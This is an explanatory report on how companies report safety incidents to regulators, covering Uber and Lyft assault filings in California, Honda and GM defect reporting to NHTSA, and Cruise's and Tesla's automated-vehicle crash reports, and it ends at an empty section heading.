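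| September 2019 to August 2020 | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Entries filed for assaults, threats and harassment | 1,573 | 18,178 |
| Entries that led to suspension or deactivation | 1,573 | 879 |
| Completed trips, in millions (two totals, approximate) | 155 and 164 | 61 and 111 |
| Filed entries per 100,000 trips | about 1 | 16 to 30 |
| Suspensions and deactivations per 100,000 trips | about 1 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

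Most of the gap disappears if only entries that fit the template's title are counted for both companies. Lyft responded to 17,299 of its entries with a warning or some "education" for the driver. It suspended drivers in 582 cases and permanently deactivated them in 297, a total of 879 that may include duplicates. With only those cases counted, Lyft's rate is higher than Uber's using one trip total and lower using the other.

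Uber's narrower reading is closer to the wording of the title, but it makes a poor safety measure because whether an incident counts depends on how the company responded to the complaint. A company that let drivers off with a warning would have fewer incidents to report than a stricter rival with the same number of assaults. Uber said that it did not automatically suspend every driver accused of a safety problem, and that most of the incidents reported to it might not warrant immediate removal.

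Uber's internal records give a rough idea of how much this left out. Uber later told the commission that California accounted for 1,243 of the 5,981 sexual assault reports in its first national safety report, or 21%. Between 2017 and 2022, 400,181 US trips led to a report of sexual assault or misconduct, an average of about 67,000 a year. If California's share of those was also 21%, Uber received around 14,000 such reports a year in the state, not counting fights, threats or racist abuse. The comparison with 1,573 drivers is loose, because the pandemic cut travel for half of the 2020 reporting year and one driver can attract several complaints. But it suggests that the commission saw only a small part of what Uber's staff saw.

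### Years of shifting definitions

The companies' answers to the commission's letters confirmed that the problem was years old. In a ruling dated 9 December 2021, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma acknowledged that definitions of sexual assault and harassment had varied since at least 2017, and that this could affect the number and types of incidents reported. The commission did not publicise the ruling. San Francisco Public Press' *Utilities Agency Admits More Problems in Tracking Ride-Hailing Assaults* (2022) brought it to wider notice in January 2022.

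Uber did not define assault or harassment in its 2017, 2018 and 2019 filings. Lyft used its own definitions, then one from the US Department of Justice, and from June 2019 the RALIANCE taxonomy that both companies use for their voluntary reports. A change in Lyft's numbers between 2018 and 2020 could therefore reflect new definitions as easily as new behaviour, so the filings were a poor guide to trends as well as to differences between the companies. Both companies maintained that they had given the commission what it asked for, which may well be true given how vague the instructions were.

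The county authority found similar problems outside the assault data. It requested the public versions of the 2020 reports in February 2022 and received heavily redacted copies later that month. It then checked how much of the required public data was present and unredacted, and whether totals that should have matched did. Uber had supplied 99.99% of the required data and Lyft 36%. Eight of Lyft's 19 public spreadsheets lacked required fields. Lyft also reported accepting 100% of ride requests across large parts of California, which the authority gave as an example of erroneous or unreasonable data.

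The 36% figure counts redacted entries as missing, so it measures what the public could see, and the commission may have held more. Uber's near-perfect score reflects only that it filled in the required fields for the cases it chose to include, not whether it reported every case.

For collisions, drunk-driving complaints and police citations, the commission had again given examples of how to report but had not required companies to follow them, and the companies again reported differently. Across all types of public safety incident, Lyft reported three times as many incidents per trip as Uber.

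Uber and Lyft both replied that they had complied with the commission's requests. They questioned the study's overall conclusions but did not answer questions about specific findings, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Local Planners Say State Failed to Track Safety Incidents on Uber and Lyft*. The commission said its staff had been working with the companies to fix many of the problems. The trip counts did improve. In the 2021 reports, Uber's totals agreed exactly and Lyft's differed by 0.004%, although heavier redactions left the authority with less to check.

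San Francisco Public Press' *Ride-Hailing's Dark Data* reports that in 2022 the commission voted to require uniform terminology in the annual reports, along with driver training on sexual assault and harassment and fixed procedures for investigating complaints. The commission had first told companies to file nine years earlier. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Uber's and Lyft's assault figures have since become comparable, because the commission has not released the later reports.

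### The $59 million fine

The commission's sharpest dispute with Uber was over the company's first national safety report, which the commission had not required. After Uber published the report in December 2019, the commission ordered it to provide more information about the sexual assaults and harassment included in the totals. Uber refused. In December 2020 an administrative judge upheld a fine of $59 million and warned that the commission could suspend Uber's California permits if the company did not pay and cooperate.

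Uber said the commission had insisted on survivors' full names and contact details without their consent, and had since "changed its tune" but fined the company anyway, according to My Central Oregon's *California hits Uber with $59 million fine over sex assault data* (2020).

Uber had a good argument for withholding passengers' names. A passenger who tells Uber that a driver groped her has not agreed to tell a state agency, and she may not have told her family. If she expects a complaint to lead to a call from a government investigator, she may decide not to complain, and then neither Uber nor the commission would find out about the driver. The rule was meant to give the state more information about assaults, but it could discourage passengers from reporting them, and the most traumatised might be the first to stay silent.

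But this argument doesn't extend to the date of an incident, the type of assault or what Uber did about the driver. The commission also had a legitimate reason to want to reach survivors, because the person who made a complaint is often the only one outside the company who knows whether anyone followed up on it.

The settlement the commission approved in December 2021 let Uber provide coded data instead of names. If each person keeps the same code, the commission can count separate complainants, find duplicates like those Lyft filed and follow a case through Uber's handling of it. But it can't call complainants to check Uber's account. That limit seems reasonable because it protects people who never chose to deal with a regulator, though a better arrangement might let survivors opt in to being contacted.

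Uber also agreed to pay a fine of $150,000, about a quarter of 1% of the original fine, and $9 million for safety measures. Together, these payments came to less than a sixth of the sum the judge had upheld. Up to $4 million of the safety money was for hiring experts on physical and sexual violence in the passenger-carrier industry, whose work would include best practices for handling complaints.

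The fine may have deterred more than its small size suggests, because Uber could not hide a refusal to comply as it might hide an incident. The commission also had leverage that no reader of a voluntary report has. It controlled Uber's permits in a state where the company accepted 166 million rides in a single year, and losing those permits would probably have cost Uber much more than $59 million.

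Uber drew these questions by publishing a safety report. Lyft did not release one until October 2021, so for nearly two years there was no Lyft report to question. If a regulator presses hardest on the company that volunteers information, other companies have a reason to wait. Requiring the same details from every company would remove the advantage of waiting, and the annual reports could have done this if the commission had written clear definitions at the start.

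### The reports that nobody can read

As part of the settlement, Uber and the commission's enforcement staff jointly asked for the release of every company's annual reports for 2014 to 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Breaks From Uber on Disclosing California Safety Reports* (2022) reported that Lyft objected and questioned the proposal's "murky origins". Lyft wanted the commission to address the matter in its ordinary rule-making. Three months earlier, Lyft had cited transparency to explain its large number of entries.

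The argument has continued, mostly about trip data (where and when each ride began and ended, and what it cost). Companies say these data are trade secrets and outsiders could use them to identify riders and drivers. The privacy concern is realistic, because someone who knows that a neighbour left home at 7:42 could look for that ride and see where it ended. The commission's answer was to round times to the nearest half hour and remove exact coordinates. In April 2023 it withdrew a planned vote so that it could look into the rounding, and in December it ordered the release of the 2014–2019 reports with limited redactions. Lyft then won a partial rehearing on whether such old data could still have commercial value.

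In August 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission voted to make most of the 2021–2024 reports public and to apply the same rules to later years. But its *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025) lets companies redact the description of an allegation and the definition, type and description of any alleged sexual assault or harassment. Even if companies had complied fully, readers could perhaps have counted the entries but could not have told a rape from an unwelcome remark, which is the distinction that matters most when two companies' totals differ.

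Lyft applied for another rehearing in September 2025. The next month, the California Public Utilities Commission suspended its decision for reports from 2021 onward (*Order Granting a Partial Stay of Decision 25-08-035*, 2025). Companies still had to submit public versions of the 2014–2020 reports between November 2025 and February 2026. Rosenfeld (2026) reported in *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't* that the public was still waiting in June 2026 for the release the commission had voted for.

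Publication became less likely on 16 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission conceded in its *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026) that it had applied the wrong legal test. In 2025 it had accepted that trip data were a trade secret but ordered their release after weighing the public's interest against the companies'. Under California law, a trade secret stays protected unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause some other injustice, and those who want disclosure have to make a specific case for it. The commission will also reconsider whether the data raise a protected privacy interest and, if so, whether rounding the times is enough to protect it.

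The dispute is over trip data such as pickup points and fares, but the suspension covers the annual reports as a whole, so it also holds up the assault and collision figures for 2021 onward. The commission could release those figures separately, since a yearly table of incidents by category and company would not identify passengers or reveal routes. The July order appears to be the commission's latest formal step. On 22 October 2026, Rosenfeld reported that a San Francisco transportation leader had renewed the call for the collision and assault data.

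### What the commission can do with its records

The annual reports still give California state figures and case details that Uber's and Lyft's voluntary reports do not. Uber's first safety report contained only national totals, and the public learned California's share from what Uber told the commission. For individual cases, the filings give the trip number, the driver's identity, the dates of the incident and the complaint, and how the company resolved the complaint. An agency could use these details to check whether a driver removed by one company went on to work for the other. It could also match the cases with police records to estimate how many incidents are missing from both.

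The commission does not appear to have published any such check. Uber and Lyft both told it that they had investigated every allegation in their 2020 filings and found most of them unfounded. The template had no field for the total number of complaints, so the commission could not use it to tell what share of complaints the companies had investigated, let alone how well. The threat of a perjury charge was little help because the commission had never defined what counted as an entry, so a Lyft official could honestly swear to 18,178 entries and an Uber official to 1,573.

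## Car makers' reports of deaths, injuries and defects

Since 2003, car makers in the United States have had to send NHTSA quarterly reports of deaths, injuries and possible defects. The rule defines its terms far more precisely than California's commission did for ride-hailing, but Honda still left out 1,729 incidents involving death or injury over eleven years. General Motors (GM) filed thousands of reports on cars with a lethal ignition switch, but NHTSA missed the defect.

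### What the companies file

In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed and cause the vehicle to roll over. People hurt in such crashes had been making claims against the two companies, and Ford had already replaced tyres in other countries. No law required either company to report the claims or the replacements to NHTSA. That autumn Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which required NHTSA to start collecting this kind of information from manufacturers.

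NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, describes the system that resulted. Companies that make at least 5,000 cars a year file reports every quarter, covering vehicles up to about ten years old. For each claim or notice alleging that a defect killed or injured someone, they give the vehicle's identification number, the date and state, the numbers of dead and injured, the components blamed, and whether there was a fire or rollover. They also send copies of field reports, which are written accounts by their own staff or representatives of problems with a vehicle, but they don't have to send copies of those from dealers.

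Car makers report consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports only as totals for each model and component code. In 2015 there were 24 vehicle codes, although a car may have more than 15,000 components, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. A company could file a faulty airbag part inside a seat under airbags, seats or electrical system.

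NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation runs statistical tests on the tallies and a text filter on the field reports to look for car models that stand out. It can then ask the manufacturer for the documents supporting an entry. In 2021 it did so for every fatal incident and 18% of the non-fatal injuries. Other staff, called screeners, read the complaints that drivers send directly to NHTSA. If the evidence suggests a defect, a screener proposes an investigation, which may end in a recall.

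### Honda's blank date field

The early-warning rule covers only written claims and notices. Klein (2014), in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, gives a reasonable defence of this limit. If spoken claims counted, it would be unclear whether a manufacturer had received one when someone at a barbecue mentioned a crash to a guest who works in car sales. Klein was a lawyer at an outside firm that already worked for Honda, which had asked him to find out why some of its claims had never reached NHTSA.

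Honda's legal department kept a computer file on each claim, with separate fields for the dates of oral and written claims. Honda's programmers used the written-claim date to select files for NHTSA. If that field was blank, their software treated the claim as oral and skipped it. But many claims began with a phone call and continued in writing, and the staff who had opened the file often didn't go back to add the written-claim date. They didn't know that the report to NHTSA depended on it, and neither the manual Honda gave them in 2007 nor its 2011 revision explained this.

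The component codes caused more files to be lost. Honda's lawyers had hundreds of codes for what a claimant alleged, and the software translated these into NHTSA's much shorter list. It could translate detailed entries such as "lack of anti-lock brakes" but not the general heading "brakes", so it dropped any file for which staff had chosen only the general heading.

Klein's team reviewed about 2,300 files that these faults had held back. Many did not need reporting, because the vehicle was too old, for example, or nobody had written to Honda. Under Honda's own reading of the rule, it should have reported 431 to NHTSA. Another 1,298, three-quarters of the combined 1,729, depended on what it means to "receive" a notice. American Honda (2014) gave NHTSA both figures. When someone phoned about a crash and Honda's investigator then obtained the police report, Honda argued that it had not "received"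 the report because it had fetched it itself.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement of December 2014, Honda conceded that its reading was wrong and agreed to pay two penalties of $35 million each, the maximum that Congress then allowed. The first was for failing to report deaths and injuries, and the second was for leaving out several kinds of warranty claim and customer-satisfaction campaigns. The order does not give the number of missing incidents, but the U.S. Department of Transportation put it at 1,729 in its own statement. On that figure, the first penalty was about $20,000 per missing incident.

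### How the gap came to light

In December 2011, Honda gave NHTSA details of deaths and injuries caused by Takata airbag inflators, which could rupture when the airbag deployed. Two NHTSA employees looked for these incidents in the early-warning database and found that about half a dozen were missing, the first such cases the agency's staff had found. When they phoned Honda, the company said two involved vehicles too old for the reporting requirement and promised to look into the rest.

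Neither side pursued it. Honda changed its data entry in early 2012, which fixed most of the date problem for new claims, but it did not send NHTSA the old ones. Klein could not establish why, and suggests that the people who knew may each have assumed someone else was handling it. Honda hired him in September 2014 and told NHTSA about the omissions in October. NHTSA opened an investigation in November. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had found evidence of missing reports and asked for an investigation, according to *Honda Fined $70 Million For Failing to Report Deaths and Injuries*.

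The quarterly filings alone could not have revealed the gap, because a report with missing claims looks the same as one from a company that received fewer claims. NHTSA's staff suspected a problem and told the DOT Office of Inspector General that one manufacturer reported less than comparable companies. The audit doesn't name the manufacturer, but every detail matches Honda. A low count could also mean safer cars, so NHTSA needed either a second list, like the one of Takata incidents, or access to Honda's files to tell the difference.

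One of the missing incidents was the death of Ashley Parham in a 2009 crash in which a Takata inflator ruptured. Honda reported her death to NHTSA that September in a separate list of inflator ruptures. It then left her death out of its early-warning report for the same quarter because the written-claim date was blank.

Klein found no sign of deliberate concealment. The date problem also affected files on pressure washers and outboard motors, which the TREAD Act doesn't cover, and the missing car claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales. These findings are good evidence about motive, even though Klein was a lawyer Honda was paying, but weaker evidence that NHTSA missed nothing important. Klein based his breakdown of the allegations on 396 of the 1,729 incidents. In 166 of those, the complaint was that an airbag had failed to deploy, and those claims would have had to be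 combined with the ones Honda had reported to see whether there was a pattern.

The settlement required Honda to file the missing reports and pay for two outside audits, with the results made public. Honda also began reporting oral claims of death and injury, which the rule does not require. This suggests that such claims are practical to report once a company has opened a file.

### An honour system

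The inspector general's 2015 audit examined how NHTSA handled the data. Over eleven months, the auditors searched the agency's database, reviewed investigation proposals from 2013 and screeners' notes on complaints from the last quarter of that year, and sat in on meetings where officials decided what to investigate. They also interviewed staff and consulted outside statisticians. They did not inspect manufacturers' records, so the audit can't show what share of incidents companies were reporting.

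NHTSA had never used its legal authority to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance with early-warning rules. The head of its defects office told auditors that it relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a company's tallies, but these requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. NHTSA discovered in 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required reports, but took no action until 2014.

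NHTSA's staff said manufacturers routinely put incidents in the wrong category. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. When companies asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide. NHTSA's investigative chiefs therefore thought the tallies were of little use.

NHTSA had not worked out what results its statistical tests would give if no car had a defect. Suppose that every quarter it tests 200 models for each of 24 codes, or 4,800 combinations, with a test that flags 5% of them by chance. It should expect about 240 false alarms each time, and an analyst who doesn't know this can't tell whether 250 flags are cause for concern. The staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. One test gave different answers when they reran it on the same data, which its developer told the auditors should not happen.

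Drivers' complaints might have made up for these weaknesses, but a single employee did the first screening. In 2014 he had to read roughly 330 complaints each working day in about half his working hours. He decided on each within seconds and passed on about one in ten.

### The ignition switch

In the GM case, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee brushed the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, starting in February 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

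Between 2003 and 2013 GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. These covered all kinds of problems, but some described the fault exactly. In 2005 a GM employee wrote that a Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder. GM categorized this report as "engine and engine cooling", a similar account of a Pontiac Solstice as "electrical", and a service bulletin about keys turning by accident as "steering".

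A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the key had probably slipped and prevented the airbags from deploying. He also found five similar complaints on NHTSA's website. GM sent NHTSA his report in 2007 but coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, and neither connected the slipped key to the airbags' failure to deploy.

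That September a screener proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and another GM model. In November a panel turned the proposal down without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had believed the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and had left the road. The screener assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and his manager did not reassign the task. In 2011 NHTSA's analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems ranked the Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for deaths. In 2012 GM began sending documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's text filter couldn't read, and staff did not notice until after the recall.

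GM's miscoding made the pattern harder to see, but the trooper had found it with a web search. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew, so NHTSA's failures don't clear the company.

### What has changed since

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, including routine checks on whether filings were complete, but progress was uneven at first. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), following up on an earlier audit, found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

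The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) credits NHTSA with reorganising its defects office, modernising its data systems and improving how it ranks risks. But Global News reported that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed their deadlines. Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long* adds that 22 of 24 investigation files lacked documents, and that staff had not followed the procedures for assessing risk in any of the eight cases sampled from 2021. These findings concern the speed and quality of investigations and don't show whether manufacturers' reports have become more complete.

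NHTSA's report to Congress, also from 2023, found that death and injury claims and copies of field reports had been among the most useful data, while tallies of complaints and field reports had been the least useful and were a heavy burden to compile. The agency proposed 24 changes. Manufacturers would have to report property damage claims and dealers' field reports individually, file death and injury claims monthly, cover vehicles up to 15 years old, and list the safety problems they were evaluating internally.

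In its *Comments to NHTSA on Early Warning Reporting* (2024), the car makers' association Auto Innovators called the proposals a dramatic departure from the original law. It also argued that NHTSA had not properly weighed the extra work against the likely benefit. A 2025 NHTSA notice still lists the old tallies among the required filings.

### When an incomplete warning is enough

A manufacturer could argue that early-warning data don't have to be complete, because their purpose is to prompt questions. The TREAD Act supports this argument, since it covers information that may help to identify defects and forbids NHTSA to impose undue burdens in collecting it.

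This defence works for common faults if every company leaves out about the same share of its claims. Suppose a sound model would produce 20 brake claims a quarter and a defective one produces 60. If all manufacturers file only half their claims, NHTSA sees 30 where it expects 10. The odds of that happening by chance are below one in a million, so the agency should still investigate.

Missing claims matter much more when a fault is rare. If NHTSA expects two claims and receives six, a count that high would occur by chance about one time in 60. If companies file only half their claims, NHTSA expects one and receives three, which would happen by chance about one time in 12. With thousands of combinations to check, NHTSA couldn't tell those three claims from the false alarms. An early-warning system most needs to catch these defects, because a serious fault usually starts with a few cases.

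Underreporting is worse when it is unequal, because it distorts comparisons between companies' models. If one company files a third of its claims and its rivals file all of theirs, a model with three times the normal number of failures will look average. Such comparisons affect decisions. In 2007 an airbag investigator argued against opening the GM case partly because complaints about airbags that didn't deploy were about as frequent for the GM cars as for similar models.

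The defence also fails when the lost information is mainly about one kind of defect. A company that writes "strange odor" for "fire" may remove most of the evidence of a fire risk while barely changing its total. Honda's unmapped codes could have had a similar effect by accident. Staff who don't know what went wrong are more likely to choose a general heading such as "brakes", so the software may have dropped some of the unfamiliar faults that NHTSA was looking for.

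Even when enough reports reach NHTSA, somebody has to act on them promptly. Companies file quarterly, so a claim that one receives in early January may not reach NHTSA until the end of May. NHTSA has since required individual reports within days for crashes involving automated vehicles.

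## Federal crash reports for automated driving

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to report crashes individually, and to report the most serious ones within a day of hearing about them. This Standing General Order fixed several weaknesses of the older early-warning system. A phone call counts as notice of a crash, and NHTSA publishes most of each report.

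Even so, GM's robotaxi company Cruise left out the worst part of its most serious crash, and Tesla filed more than a hundred reports months after the crashes they described. Much of the evidence in both cases came from the companies themselves. Cruise had sent NHTSA a video, and Tesla's own filings included the crash dates.

### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a Federal Register notice. They include carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, suppliers of automated systems, chip makers, operators of driverless fleets and small robotics start-ups. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

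A company's reporting duties depend on how much of the driving its system does. Driver assistance, or Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 3 it may prompt a human to take over, while at Level 4 everyone on board can be a passenger. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system, and Cruise's robotaxis used an automated driving system.

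A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, even if the company's vehicle didn't touch anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes hard and a van swerves around it into a lamp post, the crash counts once someone alleges that the braking contributed.

The system must also have been on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Without this margin, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for confusion over whether the car or the human is driving. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count.

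The severity of the crash then determines the deadline.

| Most serious result | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the company's vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
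| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the company's vehicle | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice, meaning information from any source and in any form, including a press report or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the claim. Spoken claims count the same as written ones, unlike under the early-warning rule, where the distinction caused Honda so much trouble.

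Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. For the narrative, the company has to bracket the passages it wants withheld and justify the request. NHTSA publishes the rest, apart from personal information.

Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, the penalty for a single late report would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum.

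### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The original order required companies to file two reports on serious crashes. NHTSA (2021) explained that the first, due within one day, allowed it to follow up immediately, while the second, due within ten days, gave the company time to gather details. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes how less serious crashes moved to a five-day deadline in 2023. In April 2025 NHTSA abolished the one-day report, effective in June, so companies now have five days to report even a fatal crash.

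The 2025 amendment also reduced the number of reportable crashes. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only serious result was that a vehicle was towed, or minor damage when another vehicle hits an automated one. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which someone drove into a stationary robotaxi. It acknowledges that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but considers reports of minor crashes less likely to help its investigations, and it still requires reports of more severe ones. However, if a software update made robotaxis stop abruptly, the first sign might be a series of minor rear-end collisions, and NHTSA would no longer receive those reports.

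NHTSA also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. This saves paperwork, but those reports made companies state that they had no crashes to report, and a false statement is easier to prove than a failure to file. Two companies with the same information about a crash also no longer both have to report it, which reduces double counting but removes a chance to compare two accounts.

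These changes make it risky to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. A fall could mean that vehicles have become safer or that companies have stopped reporting minor collisions.

In the notice of 26 May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office, which must approve federal agencies' collection of information, to renew the order's approval for three years. After receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations. In June 2026, the agency withdrew a separate proposal, AV STEP. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), AV STEP would have required participating companies to report and publicly disclose information in exchange for possible exemptions from vehicle safety standards.

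### Cruise's account of the San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, and according to Cruise it mistook the collision for a side impact. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

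Cruise's safety team and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene that night, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan investigated and found that by the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who were about to brief officials. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission.

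Different audiences received different accounts.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | On 3 October, a spoken summary without the dragging, a video that failed before that part, a written report that omitted it, and then a copy of the full video |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | On 3 October, no spoken mention of the dragging. Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of the video played |
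| California Public Utilities Commission | According to Cruise employees, an offer to show the full video, which the commission declined |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | According to Cruise employees, the full video and a discussion of the dragging |
| News media | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman, and no mention of the dragging |

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version then in force, required Cruise to file a report within a day, with a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed on the afternoon of 3 October but left out the dragging, and omitted it again from its ten-day report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise described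 the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

NHTSA therefore had a video that contradicted Cruise's written account on the day it received that account. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

Omitting the dragging would not have changed any count, since the crash was one pedestrian collision either way. But it made the robotaxi appear to have done about as well as it could, by stopping after it hit a person whom another car had thrown in front of it. The failure that engineers needed to fix came afterwards, when the car started moving again. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

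### What the law firm found

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video and letting it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise explained what the officials had missed. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024).

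The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. It did not interview any of the regulators and could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. But its central finding has some support, because a company determined to hide the dragging from NHTSA would be very unlikely to send the agency a video of it within hours.

Cruise also wrote two reports after its leaders had discussed the dragging, and a bad internet connection can't explain those. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise may have decided that sending the video was enough disclosure and used the written report to give its preferred version. Even so, anyone who relied on the report would have had a false picture of the crash.

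### The fines and the lost permit

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. It also had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. The consent order records that Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and amended four to add missing details about what the automated system had done. Those gaps might have stayed in the database without the San Francisco case.

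The criminal case added a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and could revive it in that time if Cruise broke the terms. California's utilities commission could have fined Cruise $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000. Even counting that offer, the payments total about $2.1 million, or $2,200 for each of Cruise's 950 cars.

Losing the permit was far more damaging to Cruise than the fines. Chapman (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reports that Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. It also replaced its senior management and cut many jobs. If each of the 950 cars could have brought in $100 a day (an invented figure), idling the fleet for 22 days would have cost more than all the fines.

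The suspension was only partly a penalty for concealment. California regulators also said the cars were a danger to the public, so Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had described the dragging in every meeting. If so, the threat of suspension gave Cruise a reason to stay quiet as well as a reason to be honest.

Suppose an honest report would have cost Cruise $100 million in lost business, and getting caught concealing the facts would have cost the same plus $2 million in fines. By the incentive formula from the first section, honesty would have saved money only if the chance of discovery was at least 98%. The chance may well have been that high after a crash on a city street, with cameras running and an ambulance on its way, but it would be much lower for a less visible failure. A regulator could strengthen the incentive to report honestly by suspending companies for longer when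 they conceal what happened than when they report it promptly.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 such reports. Many of the reports have consecutive reference numbers, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches.

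The explanation was a fault in data collection. As NHTSA understood it, Tesla had found that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes were failing to do so, and had begun working through the older data. NHTSA also had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars had affected Tesla's knowledge of crashes.

Whether the reports were legally late depends on whether the crash data had reached Tesla. If a car's module failed and nobody contacted Tesla, the company had no notice of the crash, and a report filed months later could still meet the deadline. But if the data reached Tesla's computers and its software failed to flag the crash, NHTSA has a good argument that Tesla had notice when the data arrived. The definition of notice covers information from internal sources in any form, whether or not an employee has read it.

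NHTSA therefore asked for the date Tesla first received notice of each crash. It also asked for a list of system outages since August 2021, an account of who checked the reports for completeness and how often, and the name of any data source that might still be missing crashes.

NHTSA had also received allegations that Tesla was leaving out crashes that drivers had reported directly to the company. In its September letter, NHTSA demanded a list of every such unreported crash, with the owner's contact details, the vehicle's identification number and any related lawsuit. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped that demand and instead asked Tesla to explain how it handled complaints and lawsuits that its other data, such as telematics (data that cars transmit to the company), did not support.

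The original request, for a list of customer claims, would have been more useful for measuring completeness because the claims could be compared with Tesla's crash reports case by case. A description of Tesla's procedures doesn't show how many crashes are missing. The procedures still matter because the order doesn't let a company wait for telematics to confirm a customer's account before reporting a crash, as NHTSA repeated in its May 2026 notice.

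In the revised letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, and cited a news article in which Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025. If NHTSA treated each of the 123 reports as a separate daily violation, the penalties would reach the legal maximum in 41 days.

The late reports were easy to find because each one included the month of the crash. This method can't find crashes that Tesla never reported, so NHTSA had to rely on customers and journalists for those.

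### What is missing when companies comply

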